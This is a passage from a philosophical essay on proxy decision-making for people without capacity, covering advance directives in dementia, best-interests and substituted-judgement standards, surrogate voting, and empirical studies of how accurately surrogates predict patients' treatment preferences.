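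Dworkin's argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. They last only as long as the person would enjoy the thing, so a woman of fifty gains nothing if someone finally gives her the doll she wanted at six. Critical interests are interests in the success of what one cares about, whether or not one is there to experience it. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation, and Dworkin thinks people can still look after it for his sake after he dies. In the same way, Leonard's interest in avoiding a degrading end is still his, although he no longer understands it.

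Dworkin would let Leonard's earlier wishes take over only if Leonard had lost, in every part of his life, the ability to act from real preference, character or conviction. Forgetfulness alone is not enough. The distinction also makes Dworkin's view milder than it first appears. The woman who told her daughter for thirty years that she hated coach trips presumably disliked the experience, so if she now boards smiling, Dworkin has no reason to keep her at home.

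Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argued in 1986 that a decision can affect only the present and the future, so the proxy should do what is best for the patient as he is now. Dworkin's boat example answers part of this argument by showing that people can satisfy a past interest now. But a boat has no welfare to consider, whereas carrying out Leonard's instruction means letting a contented man die, supposedly for his own sake.

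Dresser also argued that severe dementia may leave a different individual in the same body, in which case the man who signed the directive has no authority over that individual. This implies that the man Leonard's daughter visits is not her father, which is hard to believe. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept that the later individual may be someone new, but they think the earlier man can still have authority over him. If the later individual is no longer a person, in the philosophical sense of a self-aware, reasoning being, that authority is something like a property right, much as people have a say in what happens to their corpses. Unlike a corpse, though, Leonard is conscious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extending such a right to a conscious being is controversial.

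Jeff McMahan accepts that Leonard is the same man throughout, but argues that people's concern for their own past and future selves should weaken as the psychological connection weakens. Leonard's old values therefore count for little as interests he has now. McMahan still sides with the earlier self when the later one is no longer a person, partly because he thinks that someone with severe dementia has no strong interest in living longer, though Leonard's mornings are evidence against that.

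Jaworska noticed that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having values and acting on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease often destroys the ability to act on values first. A patient who forgets what she was told a minute ago may still care about her family or about helping others, without knowing how to act on that concern. Jaworska thinks that such a patient's present values should govern, and that her proxy should supply the practical reasoning she has lost. Whether this covers Leonard depends on what the tomatoes mean to him. Jaworska's 1999 article connects valuing something with a person's sense of self-worth, so Leonard seems to value looking after the plants if he is ashamed when he finds them wilting, but has only a preference if he just likes the hose.

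Seana Shiffrin would protect even Leonard's preference. She thinks control over one's own experience is an important part of autonomy, and Leonard exercises that control whenever he heads for the garden door. Dworkin's defenders can reply that expressing a value matters far more than expressing a preference. That is plausible in general, but less so when acting on the value would kill the person who has the preference.

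In later work, Jaworska compares how much each self could lose. The earlier Leonard wanted his life to make sense as a whole, but a few confused years at the end can do only limited damage to a life that otherwise went well. The present Leonard could lose everything he has. This comparison is the most convincing answer to his case, but the answer would change if he were frightened and in pain, because he would then have less to gain from surviving.

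In *Taking Care*, the US President's Council on Bioethics recommended appointing a trusted relative in advance, but thought that no document could replace "wise and loving choices, made on the spot". This is sensible advice about whom to trust, but it doesn't tell Leonard's daughter, who has to decide now, which choice is the loving one.

### A person with no earlier values

Ruth has never signed anything, so her proxy has no instructions to follow. Substituted judgement also fails, but less obviously, because anyone can still ask what she would choose if she understood the options. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts used substituted judgement to approve withholding chemotherapy from Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. Four years later, New York's highest court refused to ask what John Storar, who had also never been competent,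 would have chosen. It quoted a witness who had compared that question to asking whether, "if it snowed all summer", it would then be winter.

The New York court was right, because a Ruth who understood chemotherapy would be so different from the real Ruth that her choice would be a poor guide to what the real Ruth needs. In *Supported Decision-Making*, McCarthy and Howard similarly ask why a person's actual preferences should match those of someone with full information and quite different mental abilities.

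A proxy can always apply the best-interests standard to Ruth, because she can be cold, bored or in pain. But some courts have used the standard to ignore what people want. McCarthy and Howard criticise a 2007 case, *Doe v. District of Columbia*, about surgery on people with intellectual disabilities who had never been legally competent. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote that decisions should rest on a good-faith belief about such patients' best interests, because nobody knew or could find out their true wishes. But the plaintiffs had expressed clear wishes about the operations.

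Jaworska's broader reading of best interests avoids this mistake. Someone who cannot make a medical decision may still love dancing or painting, and her proxy should consider how each treatment would affect what she loves. On this reading, Ruth's love of the water counts heavily but is not decisive, because people sometimes love something that would destroy everything else they love, and Ruth could not foresee this.

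The UN committee's standard is harder to use for Ruth. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, points out that the committee asks for an interpretation in the very cases where nobody can determine what there is to interpret. One solution, which he takes from Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn, is to rely on what people know of a person's general values and desires when they cannot know her view of a particular decision. Ruth's love of the water is good evidence against moving her to a home far from any pool. It is less useful for deciding on a hip operation that would keep her out of the water for three months but might let her swim for another ten years. Someone has to weigh the months against the years, and Ruth's behaviour does not show how she would weigh them.

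Skowron's main concern is that people change when others interpret them. If staff take Ruth to the pool for four weeks to find out whether she likes it, she may come to like it because they took her, in which case there was no earlier preference for them to report. He therefore reads "best interpretation" as a requirement on how people interpret. They should respect the person's rights under the convention as well as the truth. Offering Ruth new things may change her for the better, while wearing down her confidence would change her for the worse. An interpreter may describe her correctly after either change, so we can't tell good interpretation from bad by accuracy alone.

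The committee's rule covers only adults. For children with disabilities, the convention makes the child's best interests a primary consideration and gives the child's views weight according to age and maturity. So when Ruth turned eighteen, her proxies should have changed standards, even though they had learned nothing new about her. For her, the two standards will probably lead to the same decision most of the time, provided that the proxy pays close attention to what she enjoys.

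### Working out a conception of the good with help

Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers think that a proxy can do more for someone like Ruth than add up her likes and dislikes. They argue that people with lifelong intellectual disabilities can have a conception of the good, an idea of what makes their lives go well, even if they need another person's help to work it out. Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, quote their central comparison: just as a prosthetic leg does some of the work of a missing leg, a trustee's reasoning can carry out some or all of a person's thinking. This trustee helps a person think, whereas Scanlon's protects a creature's interests. Francis adds that everyone uses notebooks, memory tricks and other people to help them think.

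Ruth's trustee might begin with the idea that swimming matters to her. When she is miserable in a cold pool and happy in a warm bath, the trustee revises the idea to warm water. When a new staff member bathes her and she pulls away, the trustee revises it again to warm water with people she knows. Silvers and Francis want trustees to look energetically for alternatives in this way. They also want Ruth to be the "sole inspiration" for the result, with nothing of the trustee's own personality in it.

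Wasserman and McMahan reply that a suit is the tailor's work, however well it fits. The wearer can show where it is too tight without becoming its joint maker. For her trustee's idea of the good to be Ruth's own, she would have to assess it or suggest changes, not just inspire it. The people they have in mind, who lack self-awareness and practical reason, cannot do this. Wasserman and McMahan make the same point about agency when they say that moving someone's arm in a way she enjoys is not helping her to move it. The problem is much smaller for Leonard, because a proxy can carry out what he once said he valued.

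This objection applies even to an unbiased trustee. Suppose two honest trustees watch Ruth for a year and record the same behaviour. One concludes that what matters to her is calm, and the other that it is company. Both accounts depend on how Ruth behaved, so she has some influence over her Thursdays. But the trustees supplied the ideas of calm and company themselves, and Ruth cannot tell either of them if they have misunderstood her.

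Francis and Silvers's method would still be useful without the claim of authorship. Ruth needs someone to make decisions for her, and decisions based on a year of watching her will usually be better than those based on what a reasonable person would want. The method would then be a careful way to find out what is in her best interests, but it would not show that she has exercised autonomy.

McCarthy and Howard also reject the prosthesis, for a different reason. They think that deliberation is normally a shared activity, and that a person may want a trustee with a personality, such as a friend whose judgement she trusts. They compare a good trustee to an octopus's arm, which explores partly on its own while the brain coordinates it. What worries them is domination, the trustee's power to decide without regard to how the person sees things. On their account, a patient endorses a decision if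 it meets three conditions:

1. The trustee can publicly justify it by the patient's own outlook.
2. The patient has had an opportunity to contest both the decision and the trustee.
3. Nobody can interpret the patient as contesting it.

She must also be able to refuse a trustee without giving reasons. These rules would protect Ruth better than a trustee's private guesswork, because a doctor or social worker could challenge the trustee's account of her. But under the third condition, a patient who never recognisably objects meets part of the test for endorsement by doing nothing. Ruth "agreed" to the plan at the house meeting in the same way. McCarthy and Howard say their account applies primarily to people whose activity clearly shows an outlook. Even with these people, mistakes are likely. They quote Kristina Chew, who writes about her minimally verbal autistic son "knowing that I may be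 very wrong about what he experiences".

### Speaking for a group

The mother at the town council's pool hearing knew one swimmer very well. If the council invites her back next year to give the views of disabled swimmers, she will be speaking for people she has never met, and some of them may not like warm water.

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself, and by what criteria. She argues that a speaker's social position affects how listeners interpret her words and how far they believe them, so nobody can pass on another person's message unchanged. Privileged people who speak for others, even with good intentions, can also make it harder for those others to be heard. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native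 Canadian women. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over", and she agreed.

Alcoff thinks people may sometimes speak for others, because keeping quiet about other people's mistreatment also has effects. She proposes four checks. Would-be speakers should question their urge to speak, consider how their own position affects what they say, remain accountable for it, and examine its likely effects on the people concerned. Where they can, they should speak with those people rather than for them. The mother could do this with swimmers who can talk. Her son, however, would not speak for himself if she stopped, so in his case the most important check is the one on the effects of what she says.

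*Speaking for Others* (Salkin, 2024) examines informal political representatives, people such as Martin Luther King Jr. who speak or act for a group without having been elected or formally appointed. In Salkin's account, the audience confers the role. If councillors start turning to the mother whenever they want to know what disabled swimmers think, she becomes the swimmers' representative, even if she never wanted to and none of them agreed to it. She then has some power over how the council treats them.

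A group can authorise its speaker after she has taken on the role. Townsend and Lupin describe people who gain authority this way when no one in the group objects. This works reasonably well if the members can object, but if they can't, anyone who volunteers to speak for them will appear to have their authority. Townsend and Lupin also discuss the opposite problem, in which an audience keeps treating someone as a spokesperson although both she and the group deny that she is one.

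Salkin thinks informal representation is permissible under certain conditions and can be the only political voice an oppressed group has. In return for their influence, representatives owe the group duties such as consulting its members, being open about what they say in its name and listening to criticism. Members can correct them by complaining or by persuading the audience to listen to someone else. The swimmers who cannot communicate can do neither. But the mother can visit the pool, watch them and talk to their families, and the council can hear from two or three people who know different swimmers, so that it can see any disagreement among them.

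### Advocates and trustees

The mother is an advocate, so she argues for the swimmers and the councillors decide. A trustee makes the decision himself, based on the person's interests. If he manages Ruth's money, he has to weigh swimming against new glasses, whereas her advocate may argue for swimming as strongly as she can and leave the weighing to him. An advocate's mistakes do less harm because the people who decide can reject what she says, though they can also reject it when she is right.

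The Mental Capacity Act, which applies in England and Wales, uses both roles. Some people who lack the capacity to decide have no family or friends whom it would be appropriate to consult. The National Health Service or a local authority must normally bring in an independent mental capacity advocate before giving such a person serious medical treatment or arranging a long stay in a hospital or care home. The advocate can meet the person in private, read relevant records, seek a further medical opinion and challenge the decision. The decision-makers must consider the advocate's report but do not have to follow it.

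The Act gives the advocate and the decision-maker different tasks. The advocate has to find out what the person would probably wish and feel if he had capacity, which is a form of substituted judgement. The decision-maker has to act in the person's best interests, taking his past and present wishes into account. This division would be sensible for Leonard if he had no daughter and his statement turned out not to be binding. The advocate could argue for what he wanted when he signed the statement, and the doctors could weigh her argument against his mornings in the garden. An advocate for Ruth, though, would have to find out what she would want if she had capacity, a question the New York court refused to ask.

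The Act would not provide an advocate for Ruth's Thursday plan. In England, the Care Act 2014 added a broader right to an advocate for people who would have substantial difficulty taking part in decisions about their care and have nobody suitable to support them. Local authorities usually commission these advocates, so advocates who may have to challenge a council's decision depend on that council for their contract.

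### Offices for people not yet born

An advocate for future generations cannot question or observe the people she represents, so she can use only one of the four standards, best interests, and only in its most general form. She can assume that people in 2200 will want clean air and water, but she cannot know their more specific preferences. Several parliaments have nevertheless created such advocates.

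In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could request information from public bodies and give his opinion on bills. He could also ask for time to prepare that opinion, which in practice let him delay legislation. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it later abolished the office.

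Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints about the environment, comment on bills, call on polluters to stop and take part in court cases. At the start of 2012, Hungary merged its ombudsmen into one office. The commissioner became a deputy to the new chief ombudsman, with less power to act independently.

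Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under its Well-being of Future Generations Act. The commissioner can advise and review public bodies and make recommendations, but cannot veto their decisions. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it because of its cost and environmental impact. The planning inspector had recommended building it, so Howe's arguments may have influenced Drakeford, but it is unclear how much.

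The Israeli office may have made enemies by delaying bills, and the Welsh office may have lasted because it cannot delay them. Three cases are too few to establish this, especially since Hungary reorganised all its ombudsmen at once. In all three countries, however, the advocate's job depends on politicians who answer to today's voters.

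## Voting on behalf of someone who cannot communicate a choice

Ruth is an adult, so unlike the people of 2200, she could be one of the voters politicians answer to. But she cannot mark a ballot, and nobody knows whether she has any idea what an election is. Under surrogate voting, another person would cast a vote for her. Supporters think this would make her an equal citizen, while some critics reply that the vote would belong to the surrogate.

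### Nussbaum's argument

Nussbaum (2009), in *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities*, made the best-known case for surrogate voting. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Equal respect for citizens requires equal political rights, including the right to vote.
2. Some citizens with cognitive disabilities can exercise that right only through a guardian.
3. The law should therefore let guardians vote for them.

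Nussbaum proposes that guardians vote on behalf of only some people with disabilities. *Supported Voting* (Khorasanee and Carter, 2021) sets out the three cases she distinguishes. Some people, such as those who read with difficulty or have severe anxiety, could vote if stigma or poor arrangements didn't prevent them. Others, like Dom, have a choice but can convey it only to a few people, so they need someone to pass it on. Others, like Ruth, may have no choice to pass on. Nussbaum would let their guardians vote in their interests, just as guardians already handle property and contracts.

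Nussbaum's strongest point is that a guardian may already vote with Ruth in mind but has only one vote to represent two people's interests. The resident who gave up his afternoon in the park for Ruth's sake likewise had one vote at the house meeting for his interests and hers.

Nussbaum also answers the objection that Ruth doesn't understand politics. The law lets people vote even if they know nothing about the candidates or do as their husbands or priests tell them. In her view, any reason for excluding Ruth would exclude these voters too.

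### Infants, wolves and the guardian's own act

Wasserman and McMahan object that Nussbaum applies her principle inconsistently. If having interests is enough for a surrogate vote, they argue, animals should have one too. They give the example of wolves, which would benefit from surrogate votes against Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska who championed shooting them from helicopters. Nussbaum's appeal to human dignity would exclude wolves, but infants and twelve-year-olds also have human dignity, and no country gives them surrogates.

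One might answer that parents already vote with their children in mind, or that children will vote when they grow up. Wasserman and McMahan reply that Ruth's parents could do the same for her while they are alive. Nor does a later vote protect children now, since nobody would tell thirty-year-olds that their rights were secure because they could vote at fifty. Most people don't think that denying a twelve-year-old a vote insults her dignity, so Wasserman and McMahan conclude that human dignity does not entail a right to vote.

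A supporter of surrogate voting can accept the comparison and give children surrogates as well, as Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) do in *Give Parents the Vote*. They exclude wolves without relying on dignity, because they give votes only to members of a political community. A German living near an American base, for example, has no claim to vote in an American election, even though it may affect him. Nussbaum's supporters can therefore answer the charge of inconsistency, but only by accepting a much larger reform than she needed for Ruth.

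Wasserman and McMahan also object that the proposal is incoherent. A vote is a decision based on a judgement, and on their view people who lack self-consciousness and practical reason cannot make such a decision. A guardian can vote to protect Ruth's interests, but cannot carry out a decision that Ruth never made. This also answers Nussbaum's point about ignorant voters. They can vote, even if they do it badly, but Ruth is left out because she cannot vote at all.

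The right to vote includes the right to vote badly or stay at home, but Ruth's guardian would have a duty to use Ruth's vote well. She could not responsibly vote for a charming candidate who planned to close the pool, and she might not be free to skip most elections, the way many citizens do.

The difficulty is clearest with juries, on which Nussbaum also wants guardians to serve. Jurors swear to set their own interests aside, so a guardian serving for Ruth would not be there to represent Ruth's interests. Nussbaum accepts that the guardian would use her own judgement and that bringing the disabled person into the jury room would be pointless. She thinks it matters that the person's name is in the pool. But Ruth would then have an equal chance only of being summoned, because her guardian would serve in her place.

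The coherence objection refutes the second premise, because a guardian who votes for Ruth is not exercising Ruth's right. But it doesn't refute the point about counting, because Ruth's interests are still not weighed and she still shares one vote with another person.

### A trustee's share of power

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey keep the extra vote but don't call it Ruth's. They think people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. People should exercise their own share of that power where they can. In their view, those who cannot assess or advance their own interests should not have the right to vote, and their share should go to the trustee most likely to take those interests into account correctly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that this exclusion may carry some stigma.

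Suppose a trip to the cinema would make each of the other five residents better off by 1 unit, while giving up the pool would cost Ruth 8. With equal votes the cinema wins by five to one, even if a trustee votes for Ruth. If votes are weighted by stakes, the pool wins by 8 to 5. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this result. When each voter's weight equals the difference the decision makes to her, the tally for each side is the sum of what its supporters stand to gain. The side with the larger tally is therefore always the option with the larger total benefit. (Their version can also give extra weight to people who are badly off.)

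The proof assumes that everyone votes for their own interests and that someone has measured the stakes correctly. In the home, a member of staff would probably measure them, and would then have more influence than any voter. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't offer the scheme as a ready-made method. They think stakes in a general election are similar enough to justify equal votes, so Ruth's trustee would cast one ordinary ballot for her.

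Nussbaum's guardian would cast the same ballot, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey openly describe the arrangement as exclusion with protection, which seems more accurate. There is little reason to ask whether somebody else would use the ballot better if it is Ruth's own, but if it is a trustee's, people can ask who should hold it and how to check what the trustee does.

### When nobody can know the judgement

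*A hard case for the ethics of supported voting* (Mráz, 2023) examines "incommunicability cases". In these cases, the voter has never communicated a judgement about an election, and now either she cannot express one or her supporter cannot make it out after a reasonable effort. This excludes Leonard, the retired surveyor with Alzheimer's disease. If he voted for the same party for forty years, his daughter has some evidence of his preference.

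An observer can infer preferences from behaviour. Over several years, a carer might notice that a woman likes being outdoors and responds better to soft-spoken people in authority. But a woman who loves parks might vote for the candidate who wants to build a community centre, because it would help educate people worse off than she is. She judges which of her preferences to act on, and others can learn that judgement only if she communicates it.

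Mráz holds that we should treat every adult as capable of such judgements, whether or not they all are. Wasserman and McMahan think that people with the most severe impairments have no electoral judgement at all. On either view a surrogate cannot carry out Ruth's judgement, so the case for surrogate voting needs another basis. Mráz tests three ideas of what it means to respect a voter.

The philosopher Ian Carter thinks that respecting people means treating them as opaque rather than transparent. A surrogate who works out Ruth's vote from her preferences treats her as transparent, so on this view the surrogate should leave the ballot blank. Doctors may still decide for a patient whose judgement nobody knows, because leaving her untreated could be cruel. Mráz sees no comparable benefit in a surrogate vote. However, he does not rest his conclusion on opacity, because he doubts that it is the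 right ideal for political equals who depend on one another.

The comparison with medicine is sound for a single ballot, which almost never changes a result, but weaker for a law that gives a ballot to everyone in Ruth's position. Some critics think these people are too few to influence politicians. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that politicians who react to every new poll would not ignore a percentage point or two of extra votes, and that as many as fifteen million Americans, nearly 4% of the population, may have dementia by 2050.

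Linda Barclay, who writes on disability and political philosophy, defends universal voting rights because legally declaring some people unfit to vote threatens their standing as equals. She would give voters plenty of help beforehand but require them to cast their votes alone. If Ruth has the right to vote and others have tried to find out what she wants, her unused ballot does not mark her as inferior.

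Mráz thinks this overlooks a loss. Someone who never helps to choose the laws she lives under has less power than her fellow citizens, even if every law happens to suit her. When this is true of a whole group with a history of oppression, it also starts to look like a sign of inferior status. Surrogate voting would not fix either problem, because the surrogates would hold the power.

**Political care.** People can care for someone by political means, as parents do when they vote for cleaner air. Mráz argues that citizens owe one another such care as equals, and that a surrogate vote could be one form of it. His argument permits surrogate voting in very specific circumstances but never requires it, because a carer can also protest, lobby or cast her own vote with Ruth in mind. Even this permission is provisional, because Mráz leaves aside other considerations, such as the integrity of elections,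 that might rule surrogate voting out.

This is the most promising of the three grounds because it is about what a vote would do for Ruth. But one of Mráz's alternatives leaves Ruth and her carer sharing a single vote, which is what Nussbaum objected to. Protest and lobbying avoid this problem, but they take time that many carers don't have.

### An aide in place of a guardian

Khorasanee and Carter reject Nussbaum's proposal for a guardian to vote on the person's behalf for a different reason. Three conscientious guardians could look at the same woman and vote three ways. One backs the party that promises more money for disability services. Another prefers tax cuts, expecting everyone to gain from economic growth. The third likes the spending plans but doesn't trust the party to manage them. Even if all three were wise, the woman's interests would count but she would have no say, like the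 subject of an enlightened monarch.

They propose an aide who works with the disabled person to develop a political preference and then casts the vote. The idea comes from Francis and Silvers's account of trustees who help a person work out a conception of the good. The aide can work in three ways:

- As an expert, the aide explains the issues in terms the person can follow. With severe impairments, the aide has to rely more on interpretation, starting from preferences such as a love of music or compassion for animals.
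- In a Socratic conversation, the aide asks questions that help someone who has clear preferences but struggles to weigh them against one another.
- In deliberation, the aide offers facts and arguments and the person responds. This might suit someone with Alzheimer's disease who has kept her values but forgets who the candidates are.

The last two methods could help many people vote, including Alec and perhaps Leonard in the years just after his diagnosis. Voting advice applications, which compare a user's answers to a questionnaire with the parties' positions, might also help, and Mraz gives them qualified support in *Political Deference, Cognitive Disability, and Voting Advice*. In *The Role of Capacity in Democratic Elections*, Kastas writes that voting demands less of people than holding office or serving on a jury, because elected representatives do most of the difficult work. That is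 a good reason for a generous standard, but it still assumes that the voter can choose a representative.

The expert method is the only option for Ruth. Wasserman and McMahan object by comparing it to the work of a tailor, who remains the author of a suit however well it fits. Khorasanee and Carter reply that the customer chooses the fabric, buttons and pockets, so the suit depends on both people. Ruth makes no comparable choices, so in her case the method is close to guardianship with better records. Her aide knows that she loves warm water, but the aide has to decide whether this favours the party that will subsidise pools or the one that will pay for more staff to take her there.

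Khorasanee and Carter partly concede this. They put people who cannot respond to prompts at all in a fourth category. They say a guardian may be appropriate for this group but don't argue for it. Ruth responds to many things, but as far as anyone knows, none of them are political.

They also think the aide should not be the person's carer. Carers have to protect people from bad choices, whereas an aide may have to help someone reach a choice that the aide finds repugnant. People may also hide their opinions from someone they rely on for meals and baths. The aide should keep notes and perhaps video of the conversations, which only the aide, the person and an inspector can see. In the most expensive version, several aides work with the person separately and then vote among themselves on how she would want to vote. This would be especially informative for Ruth, because if three aides came back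 with three different parties, it would be hard to claim that the choice was hers.

### Extra votes for parents

Kleinfeld and Sachs would give proxy votes to parents and to the guardians of adults who cannot vote because of mental incapacity. Children are about 23% of American citizens, and Kleinfeld and Sachs think their lack of votes helps explain why schools stayed closed during the COVID pandemic after bars had reopened. Under their scheme, a single mother with one child would have two votes. Two parents who share a child would have one and a half votes each, so the child would still count once if they disagreed.

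An obvious objection is that parents would have more influence than other adults. Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that children already add to the influence of voters in their district, because states draw electoral districts by total population. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, including 4,000 children in the first and 1,000 in the second. If everyone else can vote, 6,000 adults choose one representative and 9,000 choose the other, so each adult in the first district has one and a half times as much influence. On this view, children's share of power already goes to strangers under the law, and it would be better to give it to their parents. The same is true of adults who cannot vote. The argument is weaker for a referendum or the election of a state governor, where living near many children doesn't make anyone's vote count for more.

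Brighouse and Fleurbaey would leave the children's share with the whole electorate. They agree that parents know their own children's short-term needs, but doubt that parents have any special insight into children's long-term political interests. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that parents don't have to be experts, only better representatives than a random voter in the district.

Proxies could also use the extra vote for themselves. Nussbaum recognises that a guardian might double her own vote, and relies on a "decent guardian" to keep the two sets of interests apart. Kleinfeld and Sachs point out that guardians could also misuse the money of people in their care, yet the law lets them manage it. They admit that money is easier to supervise than voting, but call the difference minor.

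Suppose 100 adults vote on whether to keep the warm-water pool, and it loses by 52 to 48. Ten of the voters are guardians, and eight of them support the pool. If each guardian's ballot counts twice, the pool wins by 56 to 54. The eight may have voted with the people they represent in mind, in which case the new rule has corrected an undercount, or they may simply want the pool for themselves, in which case each has voted twice. The ballots would look the same either way, whereas a guardian who spends the other person's money on herself leaves a bank statement. Khorasanee and Carter's notes and inspections would help, but they would make the vote less secret.

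The two proposals also give the vote to different people. Kleinfeld and Sachs want someone close to the person, with general responsibility for her life, to cast the vote, and would not give proxy votes to nursing homes, therapists or social workers. If Ruth has no individual guardian, she gets no vote under their proposal, though they expect her to benefit when other people's guardians vote. Khorasanee and Carter want a professional who keeps some distance. These choices follow from what each pair wants the vote to express. A parent or guardian is often the right person to judge someone's interests, but somebody less involved may be better at drawing out her preferences.

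Stephanopoulos argues in *Give Young Adults the Vote* that parents would misrepresent their children's preferences. In 2018 surveys, 70% of American teenagers wanted the government to do more to solve problems, compared with 53% of the typical parent's generation. He would divide children's votes among the young adults in their neighbourhood, whose opinions are much closer to the children's. In an area with 150 children and 100 voters under thirty, each of those voters would cast 2.5 votes, including their own.

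Stephanopoulos's figures compare generations, not parents and children in the same family. When Gallup asked teenagers in 2004 to compare their politics with their parents', 22% said they were more liberal and 7% more conservative. Most said they were neither, so many parents would probably represent their teenagers' politics fairly well. The survey results provide little evidence about infants, and Stephanopoulos has to assume that their future opinions will resemble those of today's young adults.

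His method has no equivalent for Ruth. Young adults resemble children partly because they recently were children, and pollsters can check the resemblance by asking teenagers. No group of voters has recently been in Ruth's position, and nobody can ask her which voters are most like her.

### The UN convention and the European Court

Courts have mostly considered the earlier question of whether a state may take away a disabled person's vote at all. Article 29 of the UN disability convention guarantees political rights on an equal basis with others. The UN committee that oversees the convention rejects poor decision-making ability as a reason for denying anyone the vote. Mráz reads the committee's "best interpretation" standard as allowing surrogate voting as a last resort. That reading fits awkwardly with Article 29, which provides for help in voting from a person of the voter's choice at the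 voter's request, because Ruth cannot make such a request.

The European Court of Human Rights applies a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and allows more exclusion. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the Court found that Hungary had violated the Convention because a man with manic depression automatically lost his vote when he came under partial guardianship. As Vrancken (2021) explains, the case established that a state may disenfranchise someone on grounds of mental capacity only after a court has evaluated that individual.

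A person can still lose the vote after the evaluation. In February 2021 the Court found no violation in a Danish case about people who had lost the vote along with their legal capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Voting, discrimination and legal capacity* describes the Court's judgment in a Spanish case three months later as a further hardening of its position.

In *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), a mother had asked a Spanish court to extend her guardianship over her daughter, M., who was about to turn eighteen and had an intellectual disability. The judge agreed, but also took away M.'s right to vote, on the grounds that M. was highly suggestible and unaware of the consequences of voting. The mother appealed in Spain without success, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against her by six votes to one. According to Vrancken, it explicitly rejected the UN convention's principles.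 The Court accepted the aim of reserving public affairs for citizens "capable of assessing the consequences of their decisions". States may exclude only people who cannot make a "free and self-determined electoral choice", and the Court was satisfied that the Spanish judges had examined M.'s case individually.

Nussbaum's point about deferential voters is stronger in M.'s case than in Ruth's. A suggestible person still makes choices, even if others can influence them, and many voters without disabilities are easily influenced or misjudge what their vote will do. Wasserman and McMahan's reply applies to people who cannot vote at all, and the judge's reasons don't show that M. was one of them.

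The European Court of Human Rights still objects to automatic voting bans. In *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* (2022), a man with psychiatric disorders had lost his right to vote because he was under partial guardianship, and so missed the 2017 parliamentary election. No judge had considered whether he was able to vote. The Court found a violation and awarded him compensation.

*The European Court of Human Rights supports removal of the right*, a European Disability Forum piece criticising the judgment in M.'s case, notes that a 2018 reform, passed before the judgment, stopped Spanish courts from removing disabled people's votes and allowed M. to vote. The reform would give Ruth the right to vote if she lived in Spain, but she would still have no way to choose a party.

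## How accurately proxies report what others want

Guardians, trustees and voting aides can follow another person's wishes only if they know what those wishes are. Researchers have tested this knowledge mostly in the relatives of patients and older people who can still answer for themselves.

### Two answers to one question

In a typical test, a researcher asks a woman to imagine that a stroke has left her in a coma, that a machine is breathing for her and that she will probably not wake up. The researcher then asks whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped. Her husband separately predicts her answer, and the researcher counts how often such predictions are right.

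*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that compared patients' treatment preferences with their proxies' predictions. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. The proxies were right 68% of the time. Proxies whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had already discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. More than 90% of the scenarios were about saving or prolonging life, so the 68% figure is a poor guide to how well proxies predict everyday preferences, such as which outings a spouse would enjoy.

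A newer review of studies that included dementia or cognitive impairment found a similar median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the results between 64% and 75% (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*). The highest result, 100%, came from an experiment in which eight proxies watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia before predicting which of three kinds of care their relative would want. Two of the six proxies who only heard a description were right. Seeing the condition may help a great deal, but 14 pairs of proxies and relatives are too few to show it.

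The newer review is less discouraging about prior discussion. In one of its studies, with 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had talked to the proxy in detail about end-of-life care. In a much larger study, with 2,750 pairs, proxies were less often unsure when the patient had discussed her preferences with someone, but they were no less likely to be wrong. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, also interprets earlier research as suggesting that discussion may make proxies readier to answer but no more accurate. Detailed conversations could still help more than passing remarks, although couples who have them may already know each other better.

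Patients' own answers also change over time. Across 11 studies that asked people about their treatment preferences more than once, about 71% of the answers stayed the same. This makes proxies, who are right 68% of the time, look less careless, although the studies are too different for a direct comparison.

*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares these tests to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television show in which couples guess each other's answers. It objects that the tests assume a proxy's job is to reproduce the patient's judgement. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of the 26 experienced proxies interviewed said they had instead decided by the patient's best interests. A low score means that such a proxy would be a poor source for what the patient wanted, not that she chose badly.

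### Always guessing the commonest answer

A proxy's score also depends on how much patients' preferences differ. Another study, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patient-proxy pairs about an imagined stroke. In one scenario, the patient could choose either tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or no treatment. Of the 200 patients, 195 wanted the drug, and the proxies predicted 192 of the 200 answers correctly (96%). A stranger who said "yes" every time would have scored 97.5%. The proxies identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

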